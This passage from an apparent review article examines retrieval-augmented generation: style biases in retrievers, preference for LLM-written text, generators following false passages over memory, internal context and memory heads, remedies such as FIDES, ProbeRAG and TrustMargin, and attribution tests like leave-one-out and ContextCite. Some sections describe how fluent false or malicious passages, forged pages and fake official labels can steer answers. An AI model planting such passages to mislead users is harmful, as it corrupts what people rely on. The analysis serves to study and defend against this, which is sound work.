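score = (highest average rank − lowest average rank) × standard deviation of the average ranks

It is 0 when the averages are equal and about 26 when the order is the same for every question.

| Retriever | Version it favoured | Score, original question | Score, emotive question |
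|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original, but only slightly | 1.10 | 9.30 |
| LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b | None strongly | 1.35 | 11.79 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | Clear and simple | 11.29 | 4.05 |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | Clear and simple | 16.14 | 7.21 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Original | 19.29 | 16.04 |

Most embedding models favoured the original Wikipedia text or the clear and simple version, and tended to rank informal and emotive versions low. Length may explain part of this, because the energetic, friendly and emotive versions were longer than the original. It doesn't explain the low ranks of the version with slang and emojis, which was about as long as the original. The strong preference of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct for the original could simply reflect its training data, since Wikipedia passages and Natural Questions are commonly used to train retrievers.

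Cao then rewrote the questions in the same nine styles. Most embedding models now favoured passages in the style of the question, so a question with slang and emojis brought up the passage with slang and emojis. The last three models in the table mostly favoured the same style whatever the style of the question. Two of them, multilingual-e5-large-instruct and SFR-Embedding-2_R, were the only models with LLM-written text in their fine-tuning data, which Cao suggests is why they favoured simple prose. Two models are limited evidence, but LLM2Vec-Mistral-7b, built on the same language model as SFR-Embedding-2_R, had a much lower score, which points to the fine-tuning rather than the underlying language model.

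All ten passages were meant to contain the same answer, so in this test it doesn't matter which one is retrieved. In a real corpus, though, style often varies with the source. A visitor who asks about the Harwick museum in slang might get a forum post from two summers ago, while one who asks formally gets the museum's own page. The two could receive different closing days because of how they write.

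### How strong is style compared with topic?

The topic never varies in this comparison, so these results don't show that embeddings mostly capture style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tests embeddings when style competes with content, using a benchmark of 96 datasets on tasks such as finding other texts by the same author. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose model, scored 34.72 out of 100, slightly below the 36.47 scored by a plain count of function words such as "the" and "you". The best model built for style scored 50.82.

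In one STEB task, the model has to match texts by style when another text on the same topic is included as a distractor. Qwen3-Embedding-8B succeeded 23% of the time and the older all-mpnet-base-v2 15% of the time, because they tended to match texts by topic instead. StyleDistance, a model trained to separate style from content, succeeded 44% of the time.

General-purpose embeddings still contain some information about style. In another task, a simple classifier used a text's embedding to sort each of the text's linguistic features into one of five equally common levels. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the classifier was right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

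In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) found traces of both subject and style in the embeddings of literary texts. The French writer Raymond Queneau told one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon wrote tiny news items on many subjects in one style. The team took 73 texts from each and had GPT-4o retell Queneau's story in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's news in Queneau's styles. They then used an algorithm to sort the unlabelled embeddings into four groups. With the English texts and the model mistral-embed, the groups matched the real ones with a score of 0.65 out of 1. However, the real groups differed in more than subject and style. GPT-4o wrote half the texts, and its instructions for retelling the bus story in English set a limit of 30 words.

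It seems that topic usually matters more than style, and that style decides between passages on the same topic. This is awkward for a system that has to track a fact, because the March and April copies of a page, or a true account and a false one, are on the same topic.

### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Language models write a growing share of the text in real corpora. In 2023 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers rank LLM-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect now called "source bias". Cao repeated the comparison with the same rewriting prompt and mostly found the opposite. Of the embedding models he tested, only all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the older baselines, favoured the default LLM rewrite over the human original.

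*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. The study tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with LLM versions. Its measure weights each of the top five passages by 1 / log₂(1 + i), where i is the passage's rank, and subtracts the LLM passages' share of the total weight from the human passages' share. If LLM passages rank first and second and human passages rank third to fifth, the result is −0.11.

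The five retrievers trained mainly on search data with relevance labels all favoured LLM text on all 14 datasets, though not always by a statistically significant amount. DRAGON, one of the five, averaged about −0.10, close to the example just given. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without labels, and some of these strongly favoured human text. Most of the models Cao tested were general-purpose, so his results fit this pattern.

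To test the cause, the team trained three of the unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO's relevance labels. On MS MARCO itself, both Contriever (+0.280 to +0.012) and SimCSE (+0.384 to −0.053) lost their preference for human text. On HotpotQA, Contriever instead went from a clear preference for LLM text (−0.273) to almost none.

Huang and colleagues trace the effect to the relevance labels. In MS MARCO, the passages marked relevant are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and their words are slightly rarer. LLM rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that helps separate positives from negatives, and predictability helps a little. A retriever that learns to score predictable prose higher for this reason will also score LLM prose higher.

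There is little direct evidence that predictability is the link. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its retrieval score was at most 0.033 in absolute value, enough to explain about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Other properties of LLM prose must matter more. Length is one candidate, since the LLM versions were often shorter, but the five retrievers still preferred them after the team lengthened them. Huang and colleagues call relevance labels a plausible contributor but not the sole cause.

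### Fluent and false

A machine-written passage harms the visitor only if it gives the wrong closing day. The serious case is when the generator receives such a passage together with a correct but clumsily written page. *Align Documents to Questions* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing a correct retrieved document with an incorrect one written by a language model. Given these pairs, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 19.4% of the questions from Natural Questions and 17.2% of those from TriviaQA. Mistral-7B correctly answered 16.1% and 14.2%, respectively.

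The generators usually gave a wrong answer even though the right document was in the prompt each time. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so these are not error rates for ordinary use, and both generators are small models from 2024.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a "stylistic bias" towards fluent text that addresses the question. They measure style by the average log probability that a language model gives each token of the question after reading the document. It was −2.53 for retrieved documents and −1.35 for generated ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.08 and 0.26 per token. But this measure also depends on content, because a question is easier to predict after a document about exactly that question. "The Harwick Maritime Museum shuts on Mondays" would score well in any tone, while a well-written page that mentions the closing day only in passing, in a history of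 the building, would score badly. The generators may simply have followed the more direct statement.

The generator's own training is another possible explanation. A false passage written by one language model may repeat an error that other language models also learned in training. The generator could then answer "Monday" because of the passage, its training, or both, and the experiment can't show which.

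An experimenter could separate the effect of style from other influences by swapping the styles of two passages. The passages would be equal in length, one giving Tuesday and the other Wednesday. In one trial the Tuesday passage would be polished and the Wednesday passage clumsy, and in the next the styles would be reversed. Suppose the system answers "Tuesday" in 80% of trials when the Tuesday passage is polished and in 30% when it is clumsy, and otherwise always answers "Wednesday". Style then makes a difference of 50 percentage points. The average of the two rates, 55%, shows only a slight lean towards Tuesday for other reasons, such as memory. The experimenter would also have to vary the order of the passages.

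### When phrasing carries content

All these tests are meant to change the style and leave the facts alone, but the two can't always be separated. If a blogger writes "Oh sure, the Harwick museum is *always* open on Tuesdays, I loved staring at that locked door", the tone reverses the literal meaning. A system that ignored the tone would wrongly conclude that the museum is open on Tuesdays. Adherence doesn't require the answer to stay the same when this tone changes, because the sarcasm is part of what the blogger is claiming.

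Leading questions make it hard to separate the effect of tone from the effect of a suggested answer. "Come on, the museum shuts on Mondays, doesn't it?" is more insistent than the plain question, and it also suggests an answer. If the system replies "Yes, on Mondays", either the insistence or the suggestion could be responsible. The word "Mondays" could also have affected the search by raising the score of every passage that contains it.

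To separate them, one can vary the tone and the suggestion independently.

| | No day suggested | Wrong day suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "On which day does the museum shut?" | "Does the museum shut on Monday or on another day?" |
| Insistent | "Come on, which day does the museum shut?" | "Come on, the museum shuts on Mondays, doesn't it?" |

A difference between the rows is due to tone, and a difference between the columns is due to the suggestion. If the suggestion matters only when the tone is insistent, only the last cell will contain a wrong answer. A further check is to suggest each of the seven days in turn. A system that tracks the fact will answer "Tuesday" every time and correct the visitor six times out of seven. If the system instead repeats whichever day is suggested, it is taking its answer from the question.

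Repeating the whole test with the same passages in every prompt shows whether the suggestion in the question affects the search or the generator. If the wrong answers disappear, the suggestion caused them by changing which passages were retrieved. If they remain, the generator followed the suggestion instead of the passages.

### Remedies

Reranking the retrieved passages partly makes up for badly worded questions. When Cao and colleagues added a cross-encoder to systems on PopQA, retrieval improved by 16.56% for reworded questions and 7.40% for the originals, and answers improved by 8.50% and 1.83%. Reworded questions still did worse than the originals, but the gap was smaller. They also tried HyDE, in which a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question and the retriever searches for similar texts. HyDE improved retrieval by 2.61% on most kinds of rewrite but lowered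 it by 5.43% on the original questions and by 11% on the translated ones, perhaps because a passage based on a misspelled name is an even worse query than the misspelled name itself.

Rerankers can have stylistic preferences, since developers mostly train them on well-edited text. In *Don't Be Misled by Style*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker called SARK on passages in varied styles. A language model labelled each passage by whether it helps or harms the correctness of the answer. The researchers report better answers from several generators on corpora of mixed style. These labels have an advantage over ordinary relevance labels because they mark a fluent passage with the wrong fact as harmful, but the right answer must be known during training.

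Huang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce retrievers' preference for machine-written text. One was to train retrievers using only other questions' relevant passages as negatives, so that positives and negatives had similar prose. The average preference was then −0.023, compared with −0.097 for standard training with added hard negatives. But retrieval quality also fell, as one would expect without hard negatives.

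The other remedy needs no retraining. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of LLM and human versions over 1,100 pairs, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction n, and removed that direction from every passage embedding v:

v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩ n

Two passages that differ only along n then get the same score. On five datasets, this left 10% to 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever. It also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 cases on text from a different language model.

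Li and colleagues studied how phrasing affects the generator by rewriting the correct documents. Their system, QREAM, uses a small language model to turn retrieved passages into direct, well-organised text about the question. When the generator was also given a competing false document, rewriting raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 19.4% to 77.4% on Natural Questions and from 17.2% to 69.4% on TriviaQA. Rewriting helped far less with ordinary retrieved passages and no competing false document, raising accuracy by 2.0 points on Natural Questions and 0.9 points on TriviaQA.

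Better style may not be the reason for these gains. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues edited the output of similar rewriters, for instance by removing the correct answer, and ran the generator again. They attribute the gains to the presence of the answer in the rewrite. QREAM's training favours rewrites that contain the answer, because it keeps only those from which the generator produced the known correct answer. A second check rewards rewrites whose statements are supported by the retrieved passages, but 9.2% of the statements in QREAM's output still lacked that support.

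A rewriter also adds a step between the museum's decision and the answer. The rewriter is a language model with its own parametric memory, so when the closing day on the visitor page changes to Wednesday, it could still write "Monday" from memory. The generator would then receive a clear, fluent and false statement in place of the page.

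## When a passage contradicts the model's memory, which does the answer follow?

Generators, like rewriters, can follow their memory instead of the passage they are given. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by replacing names in passages with false ones and asking the question again. Their models often gave the original answer, although the passage no longer contained it. Models in 2026 usually repeat the answer in the passage, true or false, unless something in the prompt leads them to use their memory.

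### One false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a sentence that named the wrong person or thing. For example, the question of who directed the film *Supercock* came with a sentence naming David Nutter, although the director was Gus Trikonis. In one version, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. In another, the model first answered from memory, then received a message stating that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence and the same question.

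| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer | GPT-5.5 gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| False sentence and question | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Model's own answer, announcement of a disagreement, false sentence and question | 85.1% | 84.0% |

The longer prompt adds both the model's earlier answer and a warning that the sources disagree. Either could explain the drop of about 14 points.

With the longer prompt, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject's Wikipedia article had more readers. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for the least-read third of the subjects and 53.8% for the most-read third. With the short prompt, only Llama showed a clear difference. Page views are a rough measure of how well a model has learned a fact. If a model never learned who directed an obscure film, the false sentence doesn't contradict its memory, so part of the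 difference is probably because fewer questions about less-read subjects involve a conflict.

The wording of the task mattered even more. The models nearly always followed the false sentence when the prompt told them to rely only on the document, but when it told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. So the 99% in the table doesn't show that Claude has a fixed preference for passages over memory. A person given a quiz question with a sentence printed above it would also assume they were meant to use the sentence.

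These were single, confident sentences, not retrieved pages, and a program scored the answers by looking for matching names. But two earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata summarises also found that text in the prompt easily displaces correct memories. In one, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible false passage. In the other, an unrelated passage made six models abandon a correct answer in over 60% of cases.

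### Why older models kept the original answer

Longpre and colleagues used questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers. They replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917 instead of on Germany. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. From the share of original answers, p_o, and the share of substitute answers, p_s, they calculated a memorization ratio:

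M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute answer 45% of the time and something else 35% of the time, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.65 = 0.31. The ratio excludes the other 35% of answers, which match neither the passage nor the original answer.

The team trained the generators, which were versions of an older language model called T5, to read one retrieved passage per question. After training on Natural Questions, they rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and gave the original up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, they gave the original up to 75% of the time. The memorization ratio also rose as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the much larger models of 2026 follow false sentences almost every time.

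Longpre and colleagues found that the quality of retrieval during training affected how much a model relied on memory. This seems to have been true of ATLAS, which was trained on passages of uneven quality. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested models that read many passages at once. According to Jeripity Venkata, these models answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time when given 50 to 100 passages. When passages disagreed, though, memory still affected which of the candidate answers the models copied.

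The altered passages were also odd. Replacing a name leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and a reader has good reason to doubt a passage about a war with Taiwan in 1917. Xie and colleagues therefore had language models write coherent false passages, and models followed these about 96% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata. However, they also found that models tended to keep their remembered answer when the prompt contained evidence on both sides, according to *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024). If the Harwick prompt contains one page giving Monday and one giving Wednesday, a model that remembers Monday will probably answer "Monday".

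### When only one of the two is right

The passages in these experiments are deliberately false, so a model that follows them gives a factually wrong answer. *ClashEval* (2024) also included cases in which the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. The models tested are from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Passage right, memory wrong: followed the passage | Passage wrong, memory right: followed the passage | Passage wrong, memory right: kept the remembered answer |
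|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% |

All four models followed correct passages much more often than false ones, even though none of them could check the facts. Claude Opus had the largest gap between the two rates, at 59 percentage points. The likely reason for the gap is that a model's confidence in its remembered answer tends to be higher when that answer is correct. A false passage also often contains a value that is implausible given what the model has learned about the subject.

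FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark by Ming and colleagues, also varies the passage. According to *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026), its 4,900 samples have passages that contradict known facts, contradict themselves or don't contain the answer. The right response depends on the type of passage. For example, if a question asks for the closing day and the passage doesn't give it, the system should say so instead of copying another day from the page.

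*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports FaithEval scores for three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest exact match score at 53.1%, followed by Mistral-7B at 37.7% and Qwen3-8B at 23.8%, but Mistral was slightly ahead of Llama by F1. The paper also reports results for a prompt that other researchers designed to make models follow the passage. Its effect on Llama depended on the benchmark. Exact match rose from 49.0% to 67.4% on the single-fact questions of ConFiQA, another benchmark of altered passages, but fell from 53.1% to 15.1% on FaithEval.

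### Copying heads and remembered facts

Researchers partly understand what happens inside a model during such a conflict. The language models in these systems are stacks of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a head can bring "Wednesday" from the visitor page to the point where the model is about to write the day. Feed-forward sublayers then process each position separately, and researchers widely believe they store much of the model's factual knowledge. Both parts add their output to the same running list of numbers, so the page and the memory can push the total in different directions, and the final answer depends on that total.

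Researchers use activation patching to test whether an attention head carries information about the day. They run the model on a page that gives Tuesday and save the head's output. They then run the model on the same page with Tuesday changed to Wednesday, and replace the head's output with the saved one. If the probability of "Tuesday" rises, the head was carrying information about the day.

Studies that alter or remove parts of the network have roughly separated the parts that use the prompt from those that recall facts. Jin and colleagues distinguished "context heads", which mainly bring in information from the prompt, from "memory heads", which mainly help recall facts. According to Jeripity Venkata, Sun and colleagues traced answers that ignored the passage to two faults. Copying heads attended to the right words but failed to retain them as the model wrote, and feed-forward sublayers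 overwrote the passage's content with remembered facts.

The division is not stable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions was not the sum of their separate effects. Turning off a "memory head" might therefore make the model follow the Harwick page but make it follow its memory over a page about another museum.

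*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* looked for a signal of the conflict in models' hidden states. The team trained a small classifier, called a probe, to use these states to tell true statements from altered versions of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right 97.3% of the time on new statements from the dataset it was trained on and between 82% and 88% of the time on three other benchmarks. Irrelevant text in the prompt made the difference less clear. The probe results fit an observation by Longpre and colleagues, whose models were less confident on the altered passage than on the original in about 74% of cases when the questions resembled the models' training data.

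A probe can show that information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. It is also unclear whether this probe detects falsehood or conflict with the model's memory. Its training labels mark whether a statement was altered, and an altered statement of a well-known fact is both false and contrary to the model's memory. If the museum changed its closing day to Wednesday after the model was trained, "The museum shuts on Wednesdays" would be true but contradict the model's memory, so testing the probe on such statements would separate the two.

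### Turning the memory up and down

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe because it changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, did this with feed-forward sublayers. They kept all the weights of two Qwen3 models fixed and added a dial, α, to each sublayer. Leaving out a normalising step, a layer then computes

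h_new = h + α · FFN(h)

where h is the running list of numbers and FFN(h) is what the sublayer adds to it. At α = 1 the model works as before. Lower values weaken the sublayer's contribution, and values up to 2 strengthen it. A small formula sets α for each layer and each word, based on h.

All the dials started at 1. The model read a question with its passage and wrote several answers, and a program scored each one for format and agreement with the known answer. Training then adjusted only the formulas for the dials, so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The team compared the model's answers with those of the unaltered model on six question-answering datasets.

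The average F1 rose from 56.0 to 67.0 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 75.1 to 75.9 for the one with 8 billion. The dials tended to move further from 1 in layers with more neurons that behaved differently depending on whether the passage or the memory was right (the correlation was 0.68 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one). Most of these neurons were in the last layers, just before the model chooses a word.

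Changing the feed-forward contributions was therefore enough to change the answers, but not all of the gain came from better handling of conflicts. On three of the datasets, the small model gained about 9.2 points from the full training and 5.3 points from training in which the program scored only the format. Each dial also scales everything its sublayer does, which includes more than recalling facts.

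### Making models follow the passage

One remedy is to train models on altered passages, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. Longpre and colleagues found that this training nearly eliminated answers from memory and raised F1 by 4% to 7% on questions from a different source. *Faithfulness-QA* offers much more training material of this kind. Ju and colleagues started with about 175,000 questions and used a program to find the name in each answer and swap it for another of the same type throughout the passage. This produced 99,094 samples. They have not yet trained or tested a model on these samples, so it is unknown how much the dataset helps.

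Some of its passages make no sense. One gives a man's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois", and the sample counts "Amritsar" as the right answer. A model trained on many such examples might learn either to read carefully or to accept anything it reads.

Training can have large effects. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* used its probe to mark the statements in a passage that conflict with memory, then trained the model to pay more attention to them, a method called ProbeRAG. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, exact match for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.0% to 91.7%, versus 77.7% for the best rival method. But ProbeRAG was trained on other ConFiQA questions, and the gain on FaithEval was smaller, from 53.1% to 64.4%.

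Other methods leave the weights alone and change how the model picks its words. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, built on an approach called contrastive decoding. The model runs twice for each word, once with the passage and once without it. Each run gives every candidate word a score z, and the method combines them:

z_final = (1 + α) · z_with − α · z_without

Here α sets how strongly to correct for memory. Suppose "Monday" scores 2.5 and "Wednesday" scores 2.0 with the Harwick page in the prompt, and "Monday" scores 3.0 and "Wednesday" scores 0 without it. Ordinary decoding produces "Monday". At α = 1, "Monday" gets 2 · 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 and "Wednesday" gets 2 · 2.0 − 0 = 4.0, so the answer changes to "Wednesday". The formula favours words whose scores rise when the passage is added.

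Earlier versions used one value of α for the whole answer. FIDES chooses a value for each word, based on how much the two runs differ in their predictions and hidden states and how much the prediction changes in the later layers. In a test with Llama-3-8B, α averaged 0.84 on the words of the answer and 0.25 on words such as "the". With FIDES, the model followed the passage 88.2% of the time on NQ-Swap, a set of altered passages based on the method of Longpre and colleagues, compared with 70.2% with ordinary decoding. The two runs roughly double the computation.

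*TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer once from memory and once with retrieved passages, then chooses between the two answers. The choice matters because retrieval can make results worse. On CWQA, a set of complex questions, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 43.5 from memory and 38.3 with passages.

| Method | Test | Ordinary RAG | Best rival | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
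| ProbeRAG | ConFiQA, exact match, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| FIDES | NQ-Swap, exact match, Llama-3-8B | 70.2 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| SPARK | Six datasets, F1, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| TrustMargin | Two datasets, F1, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.3 | 37.7 | 42.6 |

FIDES is compared with the best other method that needs no training. The scores used here for ProbeRAG and FIDES count an answer as correct when it matches an altered passage, while those for SPARK and TrustMargin count it as correct when it matches the known answer to the question. This probably explains some of the difference in effect size, since getting a model to copy a passage is easier than getting it to answer correctly.

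The baselines also vary widely between studies. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Qwen3-8B with ordinary prompting scored 64.2% in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* and 27.2% in the SPARK experiments. Both studies used exact match, so prompts or other details of the set-up must have made a large difference. It makes little sense to compare one study's improved score with another's baseline.

### Should a model follow a false passage?

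*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) sorts methods for handling these conflicts into those that favour the passage and those that favour the model's memory, and argues that current methods lean too far one way or the other. The disagreement between the two approaches is partly about what a retrieval system is for.

The case for following the passage is that people can inspect and correct a corpus. If the Harwick museum changes its closing day, somebody can edit one page and the answers will change with it. When the system gives a wrong answer, somebody can look for the page it came from. Neither works if the generator overrides pages whose claims it assigns a low probability. Those claims will include facts that changed after training, because the generator's memory of them is out of date.

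On the other hand, a model that follows every passage tracks the corpus, including its errors, forgeries and jokes. Yu and colleagues warn that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong or malicious evidence. They present FIDES as a way to make answers match documents, not as a guarantee that the answers are true. When the model's memory holds the right answer, copying a false one from a passage discards useful information.

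The quality of the corpus should influence the choice, and the *ClashEval* figures allow a rough calculation. Among conflicts in which either the passage or the memory is right, let p be the share in which the passage is right. Claude Opus would answer 0.901p + 0.585(1 − p) of them correctly, and a program that always copied the passage would answer p of them correctly. The program would be more accurate than Claude Opus when p is above about 0.86, and more accurate than GPT-4o when p is above about 0.77. Always copying the passage could therefore be more accurate than either model for a well-kept collection of official pages, but probably not for a collection of forum posts.

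Resistance to false passages also has a drawback that tests with invented facts can't reveal. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least able to change a model's answer when the fact was disputed or changes over time. These traits predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity did. In Jeripity Venkata's PopQA questions, popularity mattered and the number of edits to the subject's database entry did not, but most of those questions concern facts that rarely change, such as who directed a film or wrote a book. If the finding about changeable facts holds for newer models, they resist passages most on the kind of fact people most need to look up.

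### Why one score is not enough

In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o followed false passages that contradicted its memory 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. Claude Opus also gave more true answers when the passage was wrong. Scoring models only by how often they follow false passages would make GPT-4o look about twice as faithful. The same response can also succeed on one benchmark and fail on another, since copying a false name earns credit on NQ-Swap but counts as an error in *ClashEval*.

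Adding true passages to the test helps, but the generator may still be unable to distinguish a true passage from a false one. For example, the visitor page might give Wednesday as the closing day when the generator's memory has Monday, either because the trustees moved the day or because a prankster edited the page. If the question and the retrieved text are identical in both cases, the generator will give the same answer at temperature 0, and "Wednesday" is right only in the first case. No training or decoding method can get both cases right from the same input.

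TrustMargin shows what happens when the choice rests only on the model's own probabilities. It computes

M = M_prior + 0.5 · M_bind

and chooses the retrieved answer if M is above −1.5. M_prior is the average log probability per token that the model gives the retrieved answer without any passages, minus the same figure for the remembered answer. M_bind compares how much more likely each answer becomes when the model sees the question as well as the passages. This is meant to catch words that are merely prominent in the text.

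Suppose that for "Wednesday" against "Monday", M_prior is −2.0 and M_bind is 1.2. Then M is −1.4 and the system answers "Wednesday". If the model's memory of "Monday" is slightly stronger, with M_prior at −2.3, M is −1.7 and the system answers "Monday". Neither calculation takes into account the page's date or author, so a strong memory blocks the prankster's edit and the trustees' announcement equally.

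The method still helped on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, it chose the remembered answer in 60% of the cases where that answer was better, and the retrieved answer in 76% of the cases where that one was better. This gained about 41% of the F1 that always choosing the better answer would have added. But the method can only choose between these two answers, so when both are wrong, the result is wrong too.

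### What arbitration would need

Detecting a conflict and settling it are separate problems, and detection is further along. A probe that is right more than 80% of the time could prompt a system to search again or show the user both answers. Settling the conflict takes information about where the passage came from. For the Harwick question, it would help to know that the page belongs to the museum, that its last update came after the generator's training ended, and that closing days are a kind of fact that changes. A second source would also help if it didn't copy the first. A system should require stronger evidence to override a remembered date of birth than a remembered closing day, because dates of birth don't change.

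An experimenter could test for this by keeping the altered sentence the same and varying its source. "The museum shuts on Wednesdays" would appear on the museum's own page with a recent date in half the trials, and in an undated forum post in the other half. A system that answers "Wednesday" in both cases is copying the passage, while one that answers "Monday" in both is relying on memory. A better system would answer "Wednesday" when given the museum's page, and when given only the forum post would mention that it conflicts with what the system remembers. The experimenter should also swap the labels on some false pages, because a model that trusts any text with a recent date and an official name would be easy to fool.

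## How can one test whether a retrieved passage caused an answer?

When the retrieved passage and the generator's memory agree, either could have produced the answer, so an experimenter has to change or remove the passage to find out which did. Many checks of RAG systems omit this step and test only whether the passage supports the answer.

| Test | In Harwick | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Check whether the visitor page implies "The museum shuts on Tuesdays" | Whether the page supports the answer |
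| Removal | Delete the visitor page and keep the other passages | How much the answer needs that page when the others are there |
| Placebo | Delete an equally long piece of text that doesn't give the closing day | How much any edit of that size disturbs the answer |
| Contrast | Compare the probability of "Tuesday" with all the passages and with none | How much the passages raise that probability |
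| Substitution | Change Tuesday to Wednesday in every passage | Whether the answer follows the text |

### Support without cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to generate it. Suppose a museum's visitor page says "open every day except Tuesday" and the model, given this page, writes that the museum opens only on Tuesdays. No passage supports this, so a corroborative method finds nothing, but a contributive method should point to the visitor page.

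Entailment checks are corroborative. They use a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, a task called natural language inference. With several passages, a common score is the best one:

support(answer) = max over passages d of P( d implies the answer )

The generator doesn't appear in this formula. If it wrote "Tuesday" without receiving any passages, the answer would score just as high when compared with the visitor page. A high score is still useful to the visitor, who can check the closing day on the page, but it isn't evidence that changing the page would have changed the answer.

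### Removing a passage

The simplest contributive test is leave-one-out. The experimenter keeps the original answer fixed, removes passage i, and calculates how much less probable the answer becomes:

dropᵢ = log P( answer | question, all passages ) − log P( answer | question, all passages except i )

If removing the visitor page lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.3, the log probability drops by log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the drop is 0.

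One can also remove a passage, have the model answer again, and check whether it is still right. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, gave the open model Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 HotpotQA questions. They then removed one passage, choosing where possible one that the model had reported using and that came from an article needed for the answer. The share of correct answers fell from 58.5% to 28.5%. It was 22% in a separate run without any passages, so the removed passage had provided most of the benefit of retrieval. For GPT-5.2, the share of correct answers fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions.

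Removing one passage at a time can understate its influence when another passage contains the same evidence. If the museum's page and the tourist board's page both give Tuesday, removing either one alone produces a drop near zero. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) notes that leave-one-out scoring of training data would likewise give two owners of nearly identical texts almost no credit. Jain and Vedam measured a similar effect with retrieved passages. On 51 questions for which the search had found at least two needed passages, they removed each one separately and then both together. In 13.7% of cases, neither single removal changed the answer, but removing both made it wrong.

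The generator's memory can also be a backup cause. If "Tuesday" is stored there, the generator may keep giving that answer after every page is removed, even if it had copied the word from the museum's page when the page was available. A small drop therefore shows that the answer didn't need the passage, but the passage may still have produced it.

### Removing passages at random

Removing several passages at once helps with the redundancy between them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, also called ContextCite, removes random sets of sources, usually sentences, and records the probability of the original answer each time. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

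log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each vᵢ is 1 if source i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and f(v) is the probability of the original answer given the remaining sources. The left side is the log-odds of that probability, which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better than the probability itself. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The weights are fitted with LASSO, which pushes most of them to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random sets of removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

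The Shapley value, from game theory, is an alternative that takes more computation. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that passage is added, taken over every order in which the passages could be added. *MaxShapley* (2025), a paper on sharing credit among the sources of an AI search engine, notes that an exact calculation generally requires evaluating all 2^m subsets of m sources. That is 32 subsets for five passages and over a million for twenty.

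Suppose the probability of "Tuesday" is 0.9 when the generator has the museum's page, the tourist board's page or both, and 0.1 when it has neither. The methods then give these scores:

| Method | Museum's page | Tourist board's page |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (change in probability) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (change in probability) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
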